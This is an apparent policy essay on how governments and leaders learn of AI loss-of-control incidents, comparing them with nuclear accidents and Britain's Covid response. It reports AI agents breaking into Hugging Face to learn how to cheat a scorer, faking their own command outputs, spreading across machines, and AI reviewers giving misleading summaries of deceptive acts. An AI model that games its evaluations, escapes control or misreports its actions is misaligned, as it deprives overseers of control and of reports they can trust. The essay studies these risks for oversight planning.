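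At that rate, the five computers would become more than five billion billion after 60 doublings, or fifteen days. The world has far fewer computers than that, so real spread would have to level off. The agent would run out of machines with the flaw it exploited and waste effort on ones it already controlled. Many computers also lack the computing power to run a capable model. Meanwhile, defenders would repair the flaw, cut connections and cancel stolen passwords.

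However, levelling off barely slows the spread at first. Suppose only 10,000 computers are vulnerable and growth slows in proportion to the share already infected (logistic growth). One infected computer still becomes 16 after a day and about 2,900 after three days, compared with 4,096 after three days in the simple version.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the number doubled once a day, a 72-hour delay would multiply it by only eight. If it kept doubling every hour, it would grow by a factor of almost 17 million in one day. One of the most useful things an adviser can tell a leader is therefore how fast the intrusion is growing and what evidence supports that estimate.

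The calculation also assumes that nobody acts during the delay. If the developer revokes the agent's credentials in the first hour, waiting until morning to tell the President does little harm. A late briefing does the most harm when the next step needs the leader's authority, such as an order to companies that refuse to cooperate or a call to a foreign government.

### The missing threshold

In their 2025 RAND study, Somani and colleagues write that there is no clear threshold for an emergency response, partly because developers' published safety frameworks differ on how to escalate a risk. Experts also disagree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control and what the best warning signs are. Detection relies mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use.

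The study predates the 2026 incidents, and governments have since gained new reporting laws. But a duty to file a report does not determine when to wake a president. The American severity scale for cyber incidents is closer to such a rule, although it can give a low score to an escaped AI system that has not yet done any damage.

Researchers have proposed several things a threshold could measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven warning signs in a model's behaviour, including scheming, manipulation and deception. These would make good internal alarms for a developer, but models sometimes deceive people in tests, and a president does not need to be told each time. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* favours thresholds based on dangerous abilities, with safeguards the developer has planned in advance. Officials could use such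 thresholds to decide which models to watch, but not to determine whether one had escaped.

Apollo Research grades events by severity and persistence, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. Gruetzemacher sorts them into three classes by response: isolating particular systems, shutting down networks or computing facilities, and cutting power or production. These classes are more useful to a leader because they indicate when a decision will exceed a department's authority. But Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves out detection and verification, so the framework cannot help a duty officer work out which class applies.

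A usable threshold would rely on facts that somebody can establish in the first few hours:

- whether the developer can account for every running copy of the model and stop it;
- how many outside systems the model has entered, and how quickly the number is growing;
- what those systems do, since a power station matters more than a test server;
- whether the model has hidden its actions or resisted a shutdown, which would make the company's own logs less reliable;
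- how soon somebody may need powers that only the leader has.

It should not wait for attribution or proof of damage, because these often take longest to establish.

A government should probably set two thresholds. The lower one would alert duty officers whenever a model entered an outside system without permission or a developer could not account for a running copy. The higher one would wake the leader if the model kept spreading after an attempt to stop it or threatened an essential service within a day, or if the incident required a decision only the leader could make.

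Under these rules, duty officers would have heard about the Hugging Face breach as soon as OpenAI understood it, and the President could have read about it the next morning. The visa applications would have led only to a note to duty officers. The President would have heard about November's grounding of flights because of its effects, even if no one had yet established whether AI was involved.

#### False alarms and late warnings

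The case for a low threshold is partly arithmetic. If an unnecessary briefing does harm *C* and a missed warning does harm *L*, an adviser should warn the leader when the probability of a real emergency is greater than *C*/*L*. If a missed warning does 100 times as much harm, it makes sense to warn the leader whenever that probability is above 1%, even though most warnings near that level will be false.

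But false alarms do more harm as they are repeated. A president whom aides have woken for nothing four times may not take the fifth call seriously, and briefing officials through the night keeps engineers from making repairs. Acting on a false alarm does far more harm than hearing one. The June export order, issued over a weakness that Anthropic considered minor, led the company to withdraw two models from all its users for more than two weeks. The threshold for telling a leader should therefore be much lower than the threshold for ordering a shutdown.

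Low reporting thresholds may also have an unwelcome effect on developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 commentary from the Canary Institute, warns that if every escape requires a report, a company's reports could fall either because it has trained its models not to try to escape or because its models try only when nobody is watching. A year with few reports therefore wouldn't prove that the models are safe, but this is a weak reason to let companies keep escapes secret.

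### Proposals for earlier warning

Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would define loss of control in American law as a scenario in which an AI system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. The bill's examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions, subverts a shutdown mechanism or obtains its own weights without permission.

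The definition requires no harm, which improves on the state laws, but it is very broad. Read literally, it covers a coding assistant that cheats on a task by deleting the test it was supposed to pass. The exclusion for testing can also make the definition too narrow, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion applied, or that the test ended when the agents broke into somebody else's computers. Congress could settle this by limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

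The bill's timing is also odd, because a company would have 15 days to report an incident but would face a fine of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order that the incident might justify. The homeland security secretary could give that order only after determining that an incident "has occurred", and the bill doesn't require anyone to tell the President.

Lieu, who will chair the House Democratic caucus, wants the shutdown powers passed before the new Congress sits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. Giella (2026) notes in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that Trump threatened before the elections to veto Democratic legislation, but that AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties sometimes agree.

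Two other bills would set shorter deadlines. The U.S. House's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced by Congressman Nathaniel Moran, would give developers seven days to report to the Commerce Department, and less if serious harm were imminent or continuing. It would also cover near misses, in which only luck or an outsider prevented serious harm. Commerce would have to inform ten congressional leaders of the most urgent reports within 48 hours. It could choose whether to tell other agencies, and the bill does not list the President among the recipients.

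The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an incident report to Commerce within 72 hours. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a loss of control would be reportable even if it harmed nobody, but the official who received the report would have no duty to pass it on. The bill would also make an order from the commerce secretary the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of catastrophic risk. Even a president who heard of an incident within the hour would have to reach the commerce secretary and persuade them to issue the order.

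#### Alert lines

A direct line from developers to the government would help with the fourth stage, when a company has to decide whom to call. The Super Intelligence Force is planning a reporting system and has already told developers to disclose incidents immediately. "Immediately" still needs a defined starting point, because otherwise a company can spend a week deciding whether it has an incident. Hoefer reports that three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents the day after the task force's first meeting.

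The line should have one number, staffed at all hours, and accept incomplete reports. The person who answers should alert the FBI, the civilian cybersecurity agency, Commerce's testing centre and the Situation Room at the same time, so that no agency can withhold the news from the others. For calls from the government to developers, New York's law usefully requires each large developer to name a main contact and two substitutes to answer questions. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes letting Commerce's testing centre advise senior officials directly, with a budget of at least $84 million a year. That could shorten the fifth stage. These measures don't settle whether officials can believe what a developer tells them.

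#### Protection for companies and employees

Company lawyers have good reason to worry that an early report will become evidence in a lawsuit. Moran's bill would bar courts and regulators from using a report against the company that filed it, although agencies could still use the information to stop the danger. Victims could also sue using evidence obtained elsewhere. This seems fair, since it protects the report without excusing the company's conduct. Similarly, in aviation, people who promptly report a near miss usually escape discipline.

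Somani and colleagues also recommend disclosure channels and legal safeguards for developers' employees. An engineer who could call the government directly would bypass the executives and lawyers at the third stage. California's law lets members of the public report incidents, and New York's will do the same from January 2027, but officials in both states are required to review only developers' reports, not the public's. The FRONTIER Act would also accept reports from anyone, but it would not protect employees who lose their jobs for making one.

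Employees can be wrong, and one engineer may see only a small part of an incident, so whoever receives an employee's report should call the company before calling the President. A channel for employee reports would not have prevented OpenAI's missed warning in May, which happened because the company's own teams failed to communicate. Somani and colleagues' advice that developers write clear rules for escalating an incident and practise them regularly is more useful for that kind of failure.

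## Can a leader rely on the company that built the model?

When a developer warns the government, the leader has to decide how far to believe the warning. The developer normally understands its model better than anyone else and may be the only party able to stop it. But it also has reasons to understate the harm, because a full account could help victims sue, delay the next product or lose the company government work. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that large technology companies were pitching ideas to the White House in August 2026 to keep getting federal contracts.

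A company can also mislead a leader by being wrong. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced its break-in, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI took three more days to find out that its own agents were responsible. An honest OpenAI executive briefing the President that day, July 17, would have described OpenAI as a possible victim.

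Advisers therefore have to ask whether the company is holding something back and whether it understands what is happening. Governments faced both problems in two nuclear accidents, when a private operator had most of the information and officials had to decide whether to evacuate people.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began on March 28, 1979. *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (Kemeny, 1979) described the first fault as unimportant. A relief valve then stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. They believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

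The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that the operators had failed to recognise the plant's condition, partly because of faulty equipment and poor training. Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant, was therefore reassuring officials based on a mistaken understanding of what was happening. By the afternoon of the accident, the state's lieutenant governor was telling reporters that the situation was more complicated than the company had first led the state to believe.

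The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), did little better from a distance. On Friday morning, staff at its headquarters heard about a radiation reading of 1,200 millirems an hour. A helicopter had taken it directly above a vent at the plant, but it matched a figure the staff had just calculated for people on the ground, so they recommended an evacuation. Harold Denton, who ran the office responsible for reactor safety, was among the officials involved. Governor Dick Thornburgh advised only pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave.

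The same day, President Carter had the NRC send Denton to the plant as his personal representative. Denton arrived at about 2 p.m. with about a dozen specialists, roughly 58 hours after the accident began. The White House set up telephone lines connecting the plant, the governor and the President's staff, and Denton became the main source of information for all three and for the press.

Denton's team soon disagreed with their own headquarters, where staff feared that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode. Victor Stello, who had come to the site with Denton, correctly thought that the oxygen needed for an explosion could not build up. *Three Mile Island* (2019), a history of the accident, dates President Carter's tour of the control room to Sunday, April 1. The argument was still going on when he arrived.

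However, Denton's success had a drawback. The President's Commission found that after he arrived, the state essentially stopped sending useful information to county emergency offices, although worried residents were flooding those offices with calls about the bubble. The governor's staff concentrated on Denton and the federal agencies, and stopped inviting the head of the state's emergency agency to briefings. In an AI incident, a trusted adviser could likewise crowd out the officials who deal with hospitals and power companies.

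### Fukushima, 2011

Japan's prime minister, Naoto Kan, had a much harder time. The government inquiry's final report reconstructs his first days almost hour by hour in *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*. The operator was the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and the regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency.

| Time in March 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
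| March 11, 14:46 | An earthquake strikes, followed by a tsunami |
| About 15:42 | The plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, reports a loss of AC power |
| About 16:45 | TEPCO reports that it may be unable to get water into two reactors |
| About 17:00 | Kan asks the head of the regulator where the emergency generators are and gets no definite answer |
| About 19:03 | The government declares a nuclear emergency |
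| March 12, about 7:11 | Kan meets Yoshida at the plant |
| 15:36 | The building around reactor 1 explodes; Kan's advisers learn of it from television |
| March 13, morning | TEPCO sends liaison staff, fax machines and computers to the Prime Minister's office |
| March 15, about 5:30 | Kan announces a joint headquarters inside TEPCO |

More than two hours passed between TEPCO's report about the reactors and the emergency declaration. The regulator spent some of that time checking the report. Then Kan asked about the risk of a meltdown and the law, but his officials could not answer many of his questions and had not brought the legal texts. Kan left for a meeting of party leaders before he approved the declaration.

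TEPCO sent four people to Kan on the first evening, led by a senior executive, but the company had not given them detailed information either. TEPCO had always expected to report to the regulator and had no plan for stationing staff with the Prime Minister. Its people depended on mobile phones, which did not work in the basement crisis centre.

Kan had studied physics, and thought he knew more about nuclear technology than the ministers around him, so he flew to the plant himself. The trip put him in touch with Yoshida, who knew the reactors far better than TEPCO's representatives in Tokyo. It also took the Prime Minister away from his office while the government was responding to an earthquake, a tsunami and a nuclear emergency. Sending someone like Denton would have been better, but Kan had nobody he trusted enough.

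Kan and his aides later telephoned Yoshida directly, which created another problem. TEPCO's representatives also passed advice from the discussions in the Prime Minister's office back to the plant. Yoshida had usually reached the same conclusion already. On several occasions, he and TEPCO's head office disagreed with the advice but gave it weight because it came from the Prime Minister's office, including advice about pumping seawater into reactor 1. A leader who calls an AI developer's engineers for information could cause similar trouble, because an engineer may treat the leader's question as an order.

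The worst misunderstanding came on the night of March 14, when TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, telephoned the head of the regulator and two ministers about withdrawing workers from the plant. The regulator understood that some would leave. The ministers thought TEPCO meant to abandon the reactors, and at about 3:00 a.m. they took the matter to Kan. An hour later Shimizu told Kan that TEPCO was not planning to abandon them. The inquiry could not establish exactly what Shimizu had told the ministers. A developer's assurance that it has "shut the model down" could cause the same confusion, since it might mean the company has ended one test, closed its public service or stopped every copy.

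The regulator's independence was also doubtful, because it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, from Japan's parliament, the National Diet, found collusion among the government, the regulators and TEPCO, according to a summary by Copeland Borough Council, then the local authority for Britain's Sellafield nuclear site. American AI oversight has a mild parallel, because the Commerce Department promotes American business and also houses the government's AI testing centre.

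### Could an AI incident have a Denton?

Denton understood reactors without working for the company, could see the plant, and had a telephone line to the White House. Kan had nobody with all three advantages. His regulators had access to him but could not answer his questions, and Yoshida, who could, worked for TEPCO. Being at the plant seems to have mattered a great deal, since Denton had taken part in a mistaken recommendation from headquarters the same morning Carter sent him there.

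Some independent AI expertise is available, but not much. Carter also had the advantage of a regulator, the NRC, that licensed nuclear plants and could send inspectors into them. No American agency licenses AI models, so an official would probably need an invitation to enter a developer's offices. Even then, the official might see only part of the incident. An official visiting OpenAI in July could have read the agents' transcripts and confirmed that the tests had stopped, but would have needed Hugging Face's help to find out what the agents had left on its servers.

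The direct line should be the easiest part, because a president can create it with one phone call. Yet the government seems to have made little use of the independent expertise it had in June 2026. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, says the Commerce Department's testing centre apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the company withdrew it. The centre's findings seem to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among people close to the President, including David Sacks, Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders.

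Speed is another obstacle. Denton reached the plant after 58 hours. If an AI intrusion doubled every six hours, as in the earlier example, it would grow more than 800-fold in that time. A government that wants its own person inside a developer on the first night has to agree on access, security clearance and a contact at the company before an incident.

### The developers' case

Developers can point out that they have often reported their own incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways (Associated Press, *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites*, 2026). Anthropic told the government about its model's visa applications. These disclosures suggest that the companies do not plan to hide every embarrassing incident.

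Their stronger argument is that the government can't answer some important questions without the company's help. After the July breach, OpenAI tested how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure under different conditions. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. A president deciding during an incident whether to withdraw a public product would badly want that number, but would have to guess it if the government had excluded the company to avoid its bias.

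But the number also suits OpenAI, since it implies that the public product is much safer than the system that caused the trouble. OpenAI also benefits from warning that other developers' models, including freely available ones, will soon be as capable. Both claims may well be true, but a leader should still want someone outside the company to check them before relying on them as a reason to keep a product online.

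OpenAI also disclosed information more slowly than a leader would need. Three days after it admitted its role, Fortune reported that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided reporters' questions. The technical report appeared on August 26 but, as Forlini noted, did not include the instructions that OpenAI's researchers had given the agents. Officials may have received more in private, but the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argued in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that what policymakers learned depended on voluntary disclosure. CNAS had warned in 2025 that such arrangements would probably be insufficient as transparency became more costly for companies.

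Employees could give officials a second account from inside the company, but they may be afraid to. OpenAI fired three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of confidential information, according to *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026). The company may have had good grounds, but an engineer who had just seen colleagues fired might still hesitate to speak frankly to a White House adviser.

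The developer should therefore have the engineers who run the system on the call, as well as executives. Kan learned more from Yoshida than from the senior people TEPCO sent to Tokyo. The leader also needs someone outside the company who can examine the same evidence.

### Who could check the developer's account?

AI security institutes are the obvious candidates to advise a leader from outside the company. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes specialists at the UK AI Security Institute trying to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making weaponised anthrax. The institute's leaders have included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ. Some of its experts might have to judge a former employer during an incident, which is a reason to disclose past jobs and shareholdings. But excluding everyone who has worked at a leading lab would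 remove much of the expertise.

The American centre has less money, but it has agreements with developers. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements cover testing before release and other research. Staff who have already tested a model will be more useful in an emergency than people seeing it for the first time. However, the main cause of the July incident was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and a testing programme built around product launches could easily miss it.

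A quick test can also be falsely reassuring. The British institute warned in July that cheaper evaluations may understate a model's cyber abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If officials test a model for three hours overnight and find nothing alarming, they should tell the leader how much computing power they used as well as the result.

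#### What outside investigators found at OpenAI

The closest thing in 2026 to Denton's visit was the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment from the company, although it covered their use of its models.

Their work changed the explanation of the attack. In many early accounts, the agents had broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to their test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, explains that agents had worked out a general way to cheat within four hours. They thought an automatic scorer might reject answers obtained by cheating, and most often joined the attack to learn how to trick it. OpenAI also acknowledges in its own account that many agents already had the correct answers. An adviser who thought the agents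 were looking for answers might have expected them to stop after finding some, but they kept going.

The investigators also found a reason to be careful with a developer's records. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately faked the results of their own commands. The cases they saw were crude tests that a reader could easily spot. They did not see agents successfully alter the original source of the transcripts, and found that agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. But establishing this took time, and an adviser could not have assumed it on the first night.

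The investigation was still far from an emergency inspection. Its results came five weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility. The agreement with OpenAI excluded three things a leader would have wanted to know: the quality of the company's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and the company's plans for preventing another one. OpenAI had also locked away the research model responsible for most of the attack. This was a sensible safety measure, but the investigators could not question the model and had to rely on records.

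The Decoder reported that in late July, about a month before publishing these findings, METR called for companies to log such incidents and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. These steps would help governments prepare, but a leader in the middle of an incident would need a much faster independent investigation, with officials setting its scope.

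#### Victims and rival companies

In the first few days, a victim may be the best check on a developer, because the developer does not control the victim's logs. Hugging Face published its own technical account on July 29, four weeks before OpenAI's, and included lines of code and evidence from its systems. But a victim sees only the attack on its own network, so Hugging Face's logs could not have shown that agents were also attacking OpenAI.

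Rival developers could offer a second opinion on how a model is behaving. Anthropic, for example, had dealt with break-ins by its own models and might have recognised a pattern in OpenAI's transcripts. But a rival could profit from a competitor's shutdown, so it should not be the one to recommend it. The model's developer would also be reluctant to show a rival anything that revealed how the model works. Officials could reduce both problems by giving two rivals the same edited evidence and asking each of them separately narrow questions, such as whether the logs look complete.

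| Source of advice | What it can offer quickly | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The model, its logs and a way to stop it | Has reasons to play down the harm, and may not understand what happened |
| AI security institutes | Public officials who have tested advanced models | May never have seen an unreleased model |
| Outside investigators | A close reading of transcripts | The company can limit what they see |
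| Victims | Logs that the developer does not control | See only their own systems |
| Rival developers | Experience with similar models | Could profit from the developer's trouble |

### When the officials' own tools run on the suspect model

Checking the evidence may require AI. A small team cannot read more than a thousand long transcripts overnight, so officials would probably ask a model to sort and summarise them. If that model comes from the developer under suspicion, the government may be relying on the company without noticing.

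METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted at OpenAI, relied heavily on the company's own GPT-5.6 models to analyse the transcripts. One of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack, although it accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, under a harmless description. The AI that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and METR judged its analysis substantially misleading. A second AI reviewer then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the behaviour. METR found no specific evidence that either reviewer had played down the deception on purpose, but a president who read only the summary would have been misinformed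 either way.

Officials should have a model from a different developer analyse the same records, and have people read a sample of the originals, especially the passages the recommendation depends on. The briefing paper should also name the models that helped prepare it. Officials need to choose the second model in advance, because commercial models may refuse to examine attack code, as Hugging Face discovered. Hugging Face used a Chinese model instead, which would be a difficult choice for the White House if the President's first question was whether China was behind the attack.

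## What did the pandemic show about scientific advice to leaders?

People also write summaries that leave out what a leader needs to know. The best-documented recent example comes from Covid-19 in Britain, where a public inquiry under Heather Hallett, a retired judge, obtained ministers' messages, a chief scientist's private notes and sworn testimony. Its first report, in July 2024, covered preparations for a pandemic, and its second, in November 2025, covered decisions at the top of government. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* describes the response as "too little, too late" but praises the quality of the scientific advice. The record suggests that the problems came partly from the science and partly from how the scientists and the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, communicated questions and answers to each other.

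### Exercise Cygnus, 2016

In October 2016 the British government rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic. More than 900 people took part in Exercise Cygnus over three days, and ministers held mock COBR meetings. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and resources could not cope with a severe pandemic, and made 22 recommendations. Many were still unfinished when Covid-19 arrived. According to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*, officials put Brexit first. In 2018 and 2019 they were planning for shortages of medicine, food and fuel in case Britain left the EU without a deal.

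Finishing the list would have solved only part of the problem. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners expected influenza and assumed it would spread whatever they did, so they concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. The Cygnus exercise did not test a lockdown, which shows that even a large and honest exercise can miss the decision a leader will have to make.

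Even the warning that Cygnus did produce had little effect. Officials had it in writing by 2017, yet in early 2020 many people in government still believed that Britain was well prepared.

### January to March 2020

SAGE, the expert group that advises COBR, first met nine days before Britain confirmed its first cases. Johnson did not chair a COBR meeting on the virus until almost six weeks after SAGE first met.

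| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 22 | SAGE holds a precautionary first meeting |
| January 24 | COBR meets under the health secretary, Matt Hancock |
| February 28 | Johnson discusses the virus with Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer |
| March 2 | Johnson chairs COBR on the virus for the first time |
| March 12 | By now, attempts to contain the virus have failed |
| March 13 | It becomes clear that Britain has several times more cases than scientists had estimated |
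| March 16 | The government advises people to avoid contact with others |
| March 23 | The government orders a lockdown |

All four governments in the UK knew of a worst case in which 80% of people caught the virus, according to Hallett's statement in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*. She calls February 2020 "a lost month".

Britain's scientific advisers lacked a good estimate of how far the virus had already spread. Britain could test few people, and the *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), from the March 13 meeting, record that data reached the modellers five to seven days late. If infections double every three and a half days, a week-old count is too low by a factor of four. Pym reports in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment* that the scientists did not advise a change of policy by March 12 because they did not know how widespread the virus was. Whitty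 also did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment.

Some of the advice was mistaken. Until mid-March, the plan was to use limited restrictions to produce a manageable wave of infections over the summer. Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser and chair of SAGE, later told the inquiry that the scientists had been "wrong" to think they could control the virus so precisely, according to the BBC.

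*Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports the finding that Hancock gave No. 10 and the Cabinet Office a misleading impression of how well the health department, which was leading the response, could cope. The department's top civil servant, Chris Wormald, did not correct it. So a leader can get an unreliable account from a public body as well as from a company.

The scientists and the politicians also seem to have been waiting for each other. In the early months, most of SAGE's questions came from the officials who ran COBR. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, quotes John Edmunds as saying that he and his fellow modellers were slow to study lockdowns in detail because it was unclear whether "such radical measures were politically acceptable". Meanwhile, ministers were telling the public that they were following the science.

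The alarm finally reached Downing Street through Ben Warner, a No. 10 data specialist who attended the meeting on March 13. David Halpern, who ran the government's former behavioural science unit, wrote "We are not ready" on a piece of paper there, and Warner wrote a blunter, obscene note, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *No 10 adviser penned graphic note on UK's readiness for Covid* (2023). The official minutes were much calmer, recording that there were more cases than SAGE had expected but that the epidemic was on broadly the same course. Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, has testified that aides told the Prime Minister the next morning that he would have to lock the country down and that no plan for it existed. Johnson imposed the lockdown nine days later.

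### What would an earlier lockdown have changed?

The inquiry's best-known estimate is that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 1, 2020. That is a 48% reduction, which implies that about 48,000 people died in the first wave. The estimate comes from a model built by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London.

Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson object that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as historical fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). Their objection to the wording is fair, because a model of what would have happened has to assume how people would have behaved. Ferguson himself told the inquiry that very few models are built to predict changes in behaviour because scientists don't understand them well enough. Ferguson also took part in SAGE, so he was estimating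 the harm done by a delay that his colleagues had been slow to challenge. Heneghan is hardly neutral either, since he was among the dissenting scientists Boris Johnson consulted in September 2020.

In a rough calculation where infections double every *D* days, starting the same lockdown seven days earlier shrinks the wave to about 2^(−7/*D*) of its size. With a doubling time of three and a half days, deaths would fall by 75%. The inquiry's 48% corresponds to a doubling time of about seven and a half days. Slower growth is reasonable for that week because people were already cutting their contacts after the government's advice of March 16. The true figure could be well above or below 23,000, but it is hard to see how the week could have made no difference.

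The inquiry also claims that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the voluntary measures of March 16 had come sooner. This claim gets less attention and is harder to test than the first, but it may matter more to a leader, because it means the delay took away the milder options.

### Faults in the advice

SAGE and its subgroups drew on more than 350 scientists, and SAGE met 105 times in just over two years. Hallett concludes that SAGE worked well and does not need fundamental change. But she finds several faults, some of which would be more serious in a faster emergency.

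#### Who was in the room

Vallance and Whitty chose the first experts themselves, mostly people who had worked on earlier outbreaks such as Ebola. Vallance admitted that the government tended to pick scientists it already knew. One modeller, Leon Danon, complained that the modelling group's advice was less robust because researchers from Imperial College and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the group.

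The risk is groupthink, in which members of a close group stop testing their shared assumptions. Hallett's first report found that groupthink had often undermined advice on preparing for emergencies, and that ministers did not hear a wide enough range of opinion or challenge what they heard.

The modellers have a reasonable defence. According to a witness statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), many countries relied on a single modelling group, and Imperial was never SAGE's only source. Whitty also warned that inviting every possible group would have made SAGE "impossibly large" and left less time for argument. But several teams can still share a blind spot, as they did over lockdown.

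#### Consensus minutes

SAGE's written advice was a set of minutes giving one central view. This practice was a response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, after which an official review by Deirdre Hine recommended that ministers receive a single, rounded statement of the science.

Mark Woolhouse, a member of the modelling group, thought this had gone too far. The minutes left out minority views, so ministers saw too few options and could mistake a majority opinion for a unanimous one. Whitty answered that he and Vallance described the range of opinion in person. That helped Johnson and anyone else at the briefing, but not officials who had only the minutes.

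Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, made the best case for consensus. He argued that a prime minister given several conflicting opinions would simply ask which one to believe, and one person's view would then decide the matter. Hallett largely agrees. She would keep the single view but have the group state how confident it is and explain what it is uncertain about. SAGE had done this only occasionally, and Whitty thought it should have done so from the start.

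#### Missing economics

No economic equivalent of SAGE existed. The Treasury supplied the economic advice but had no ready-made model of how a pandemic would affect the economy. Regular economic briefings for the Prime Minister began only in June 2020. That month officials discussed creating an economic SAGE but dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury had the expertise it needed.

The Treasury's economic advice was poor. In September 2020 it prepared a paper for the chancellor about a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. The paper called the economic effects "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly", but didn't estimate the economic damage if infections kept rising. In October Johnson was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis". Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, said there were too many unknowns to model a lockdown reliably. That may be true,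 but epidemiologists also faced huge unknowns and still gave ministers ranges and scenarios.

#### Questions and answers

The modelling group did much of its work on its own initiative. But the government had not told the scientists its aims or limits, so they had to guess which answers would be useful. Many of the questions they received were too vague to answer or far more detailed than the evidence allowed. Departments also sent requests directly to SAGE's subgroups, sometimes with nearly impossible deadlines. Whitty thought a single office should have sorted and ranked the requests from the beginning.

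SAGE's scientists heard very little back from the government. Vallance and Whitty were careful not to reveal private government discussions to them. This protected the scientists from political pressure, but they could not tell whether ministers had understood them. James Rubin, who chaired the behavioural science group, said advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole".

Ministers did not always understand the scientific advice they received. In July 2020 Vallance wrote in his private notes that Johnson had struggled with "the whole concept of doubling times". A leader who doesn't grasp doubling may think a decision can wait a few days. Ministers also confused forecasts, which estimate what will happen, with scenarios, which explore what would happen under given assumptions. In autumn 2020 the government publicly justified a second lockdown with worst-case scenarios, and the modellers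 took the blame when the outcomes were different.

The government used some version of "following the science" at 15 of its 30 press conferences between March 17 and April 17, 2020. Hallett objects that the phrase obscured who was responsible. Scientists could estimate how many lives a lockdown would save, but ministers had to decide whether that justified closing schools.

### Scotland's separate advisers

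Hallett's second report also compares the UK's four governments. Scotland is the most useful contrast because its leader deliberately changed how she got advice. Nicola Sturgeon, then first minister, thought SAGE's advice did not fit Scottish circumstances closely enough, and she disliked that her ministers could not question its scientists directly. She had Scotland's chief medical officer set up a separate advisory group, which interpreted SAGE's work and held "deep dive" sessions on particular subjects.

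About 80% of the Scottish group's advice answered government requests. Its members could also raise subjects unprompted, and did so eight times. They gave ministers their consensus view and said where they had not reached one.

The group had weaknesses of its own. The chief medical officer was supposed to be its link to ministers, but Gregor Smith, who held the post from April, attended only eight of its 40 meetings in 2020. The group had no experts in health economics or ethics. It was also set up too late to affect the first lockdown, so its record cannot show whether a different design would have saved that week in March.

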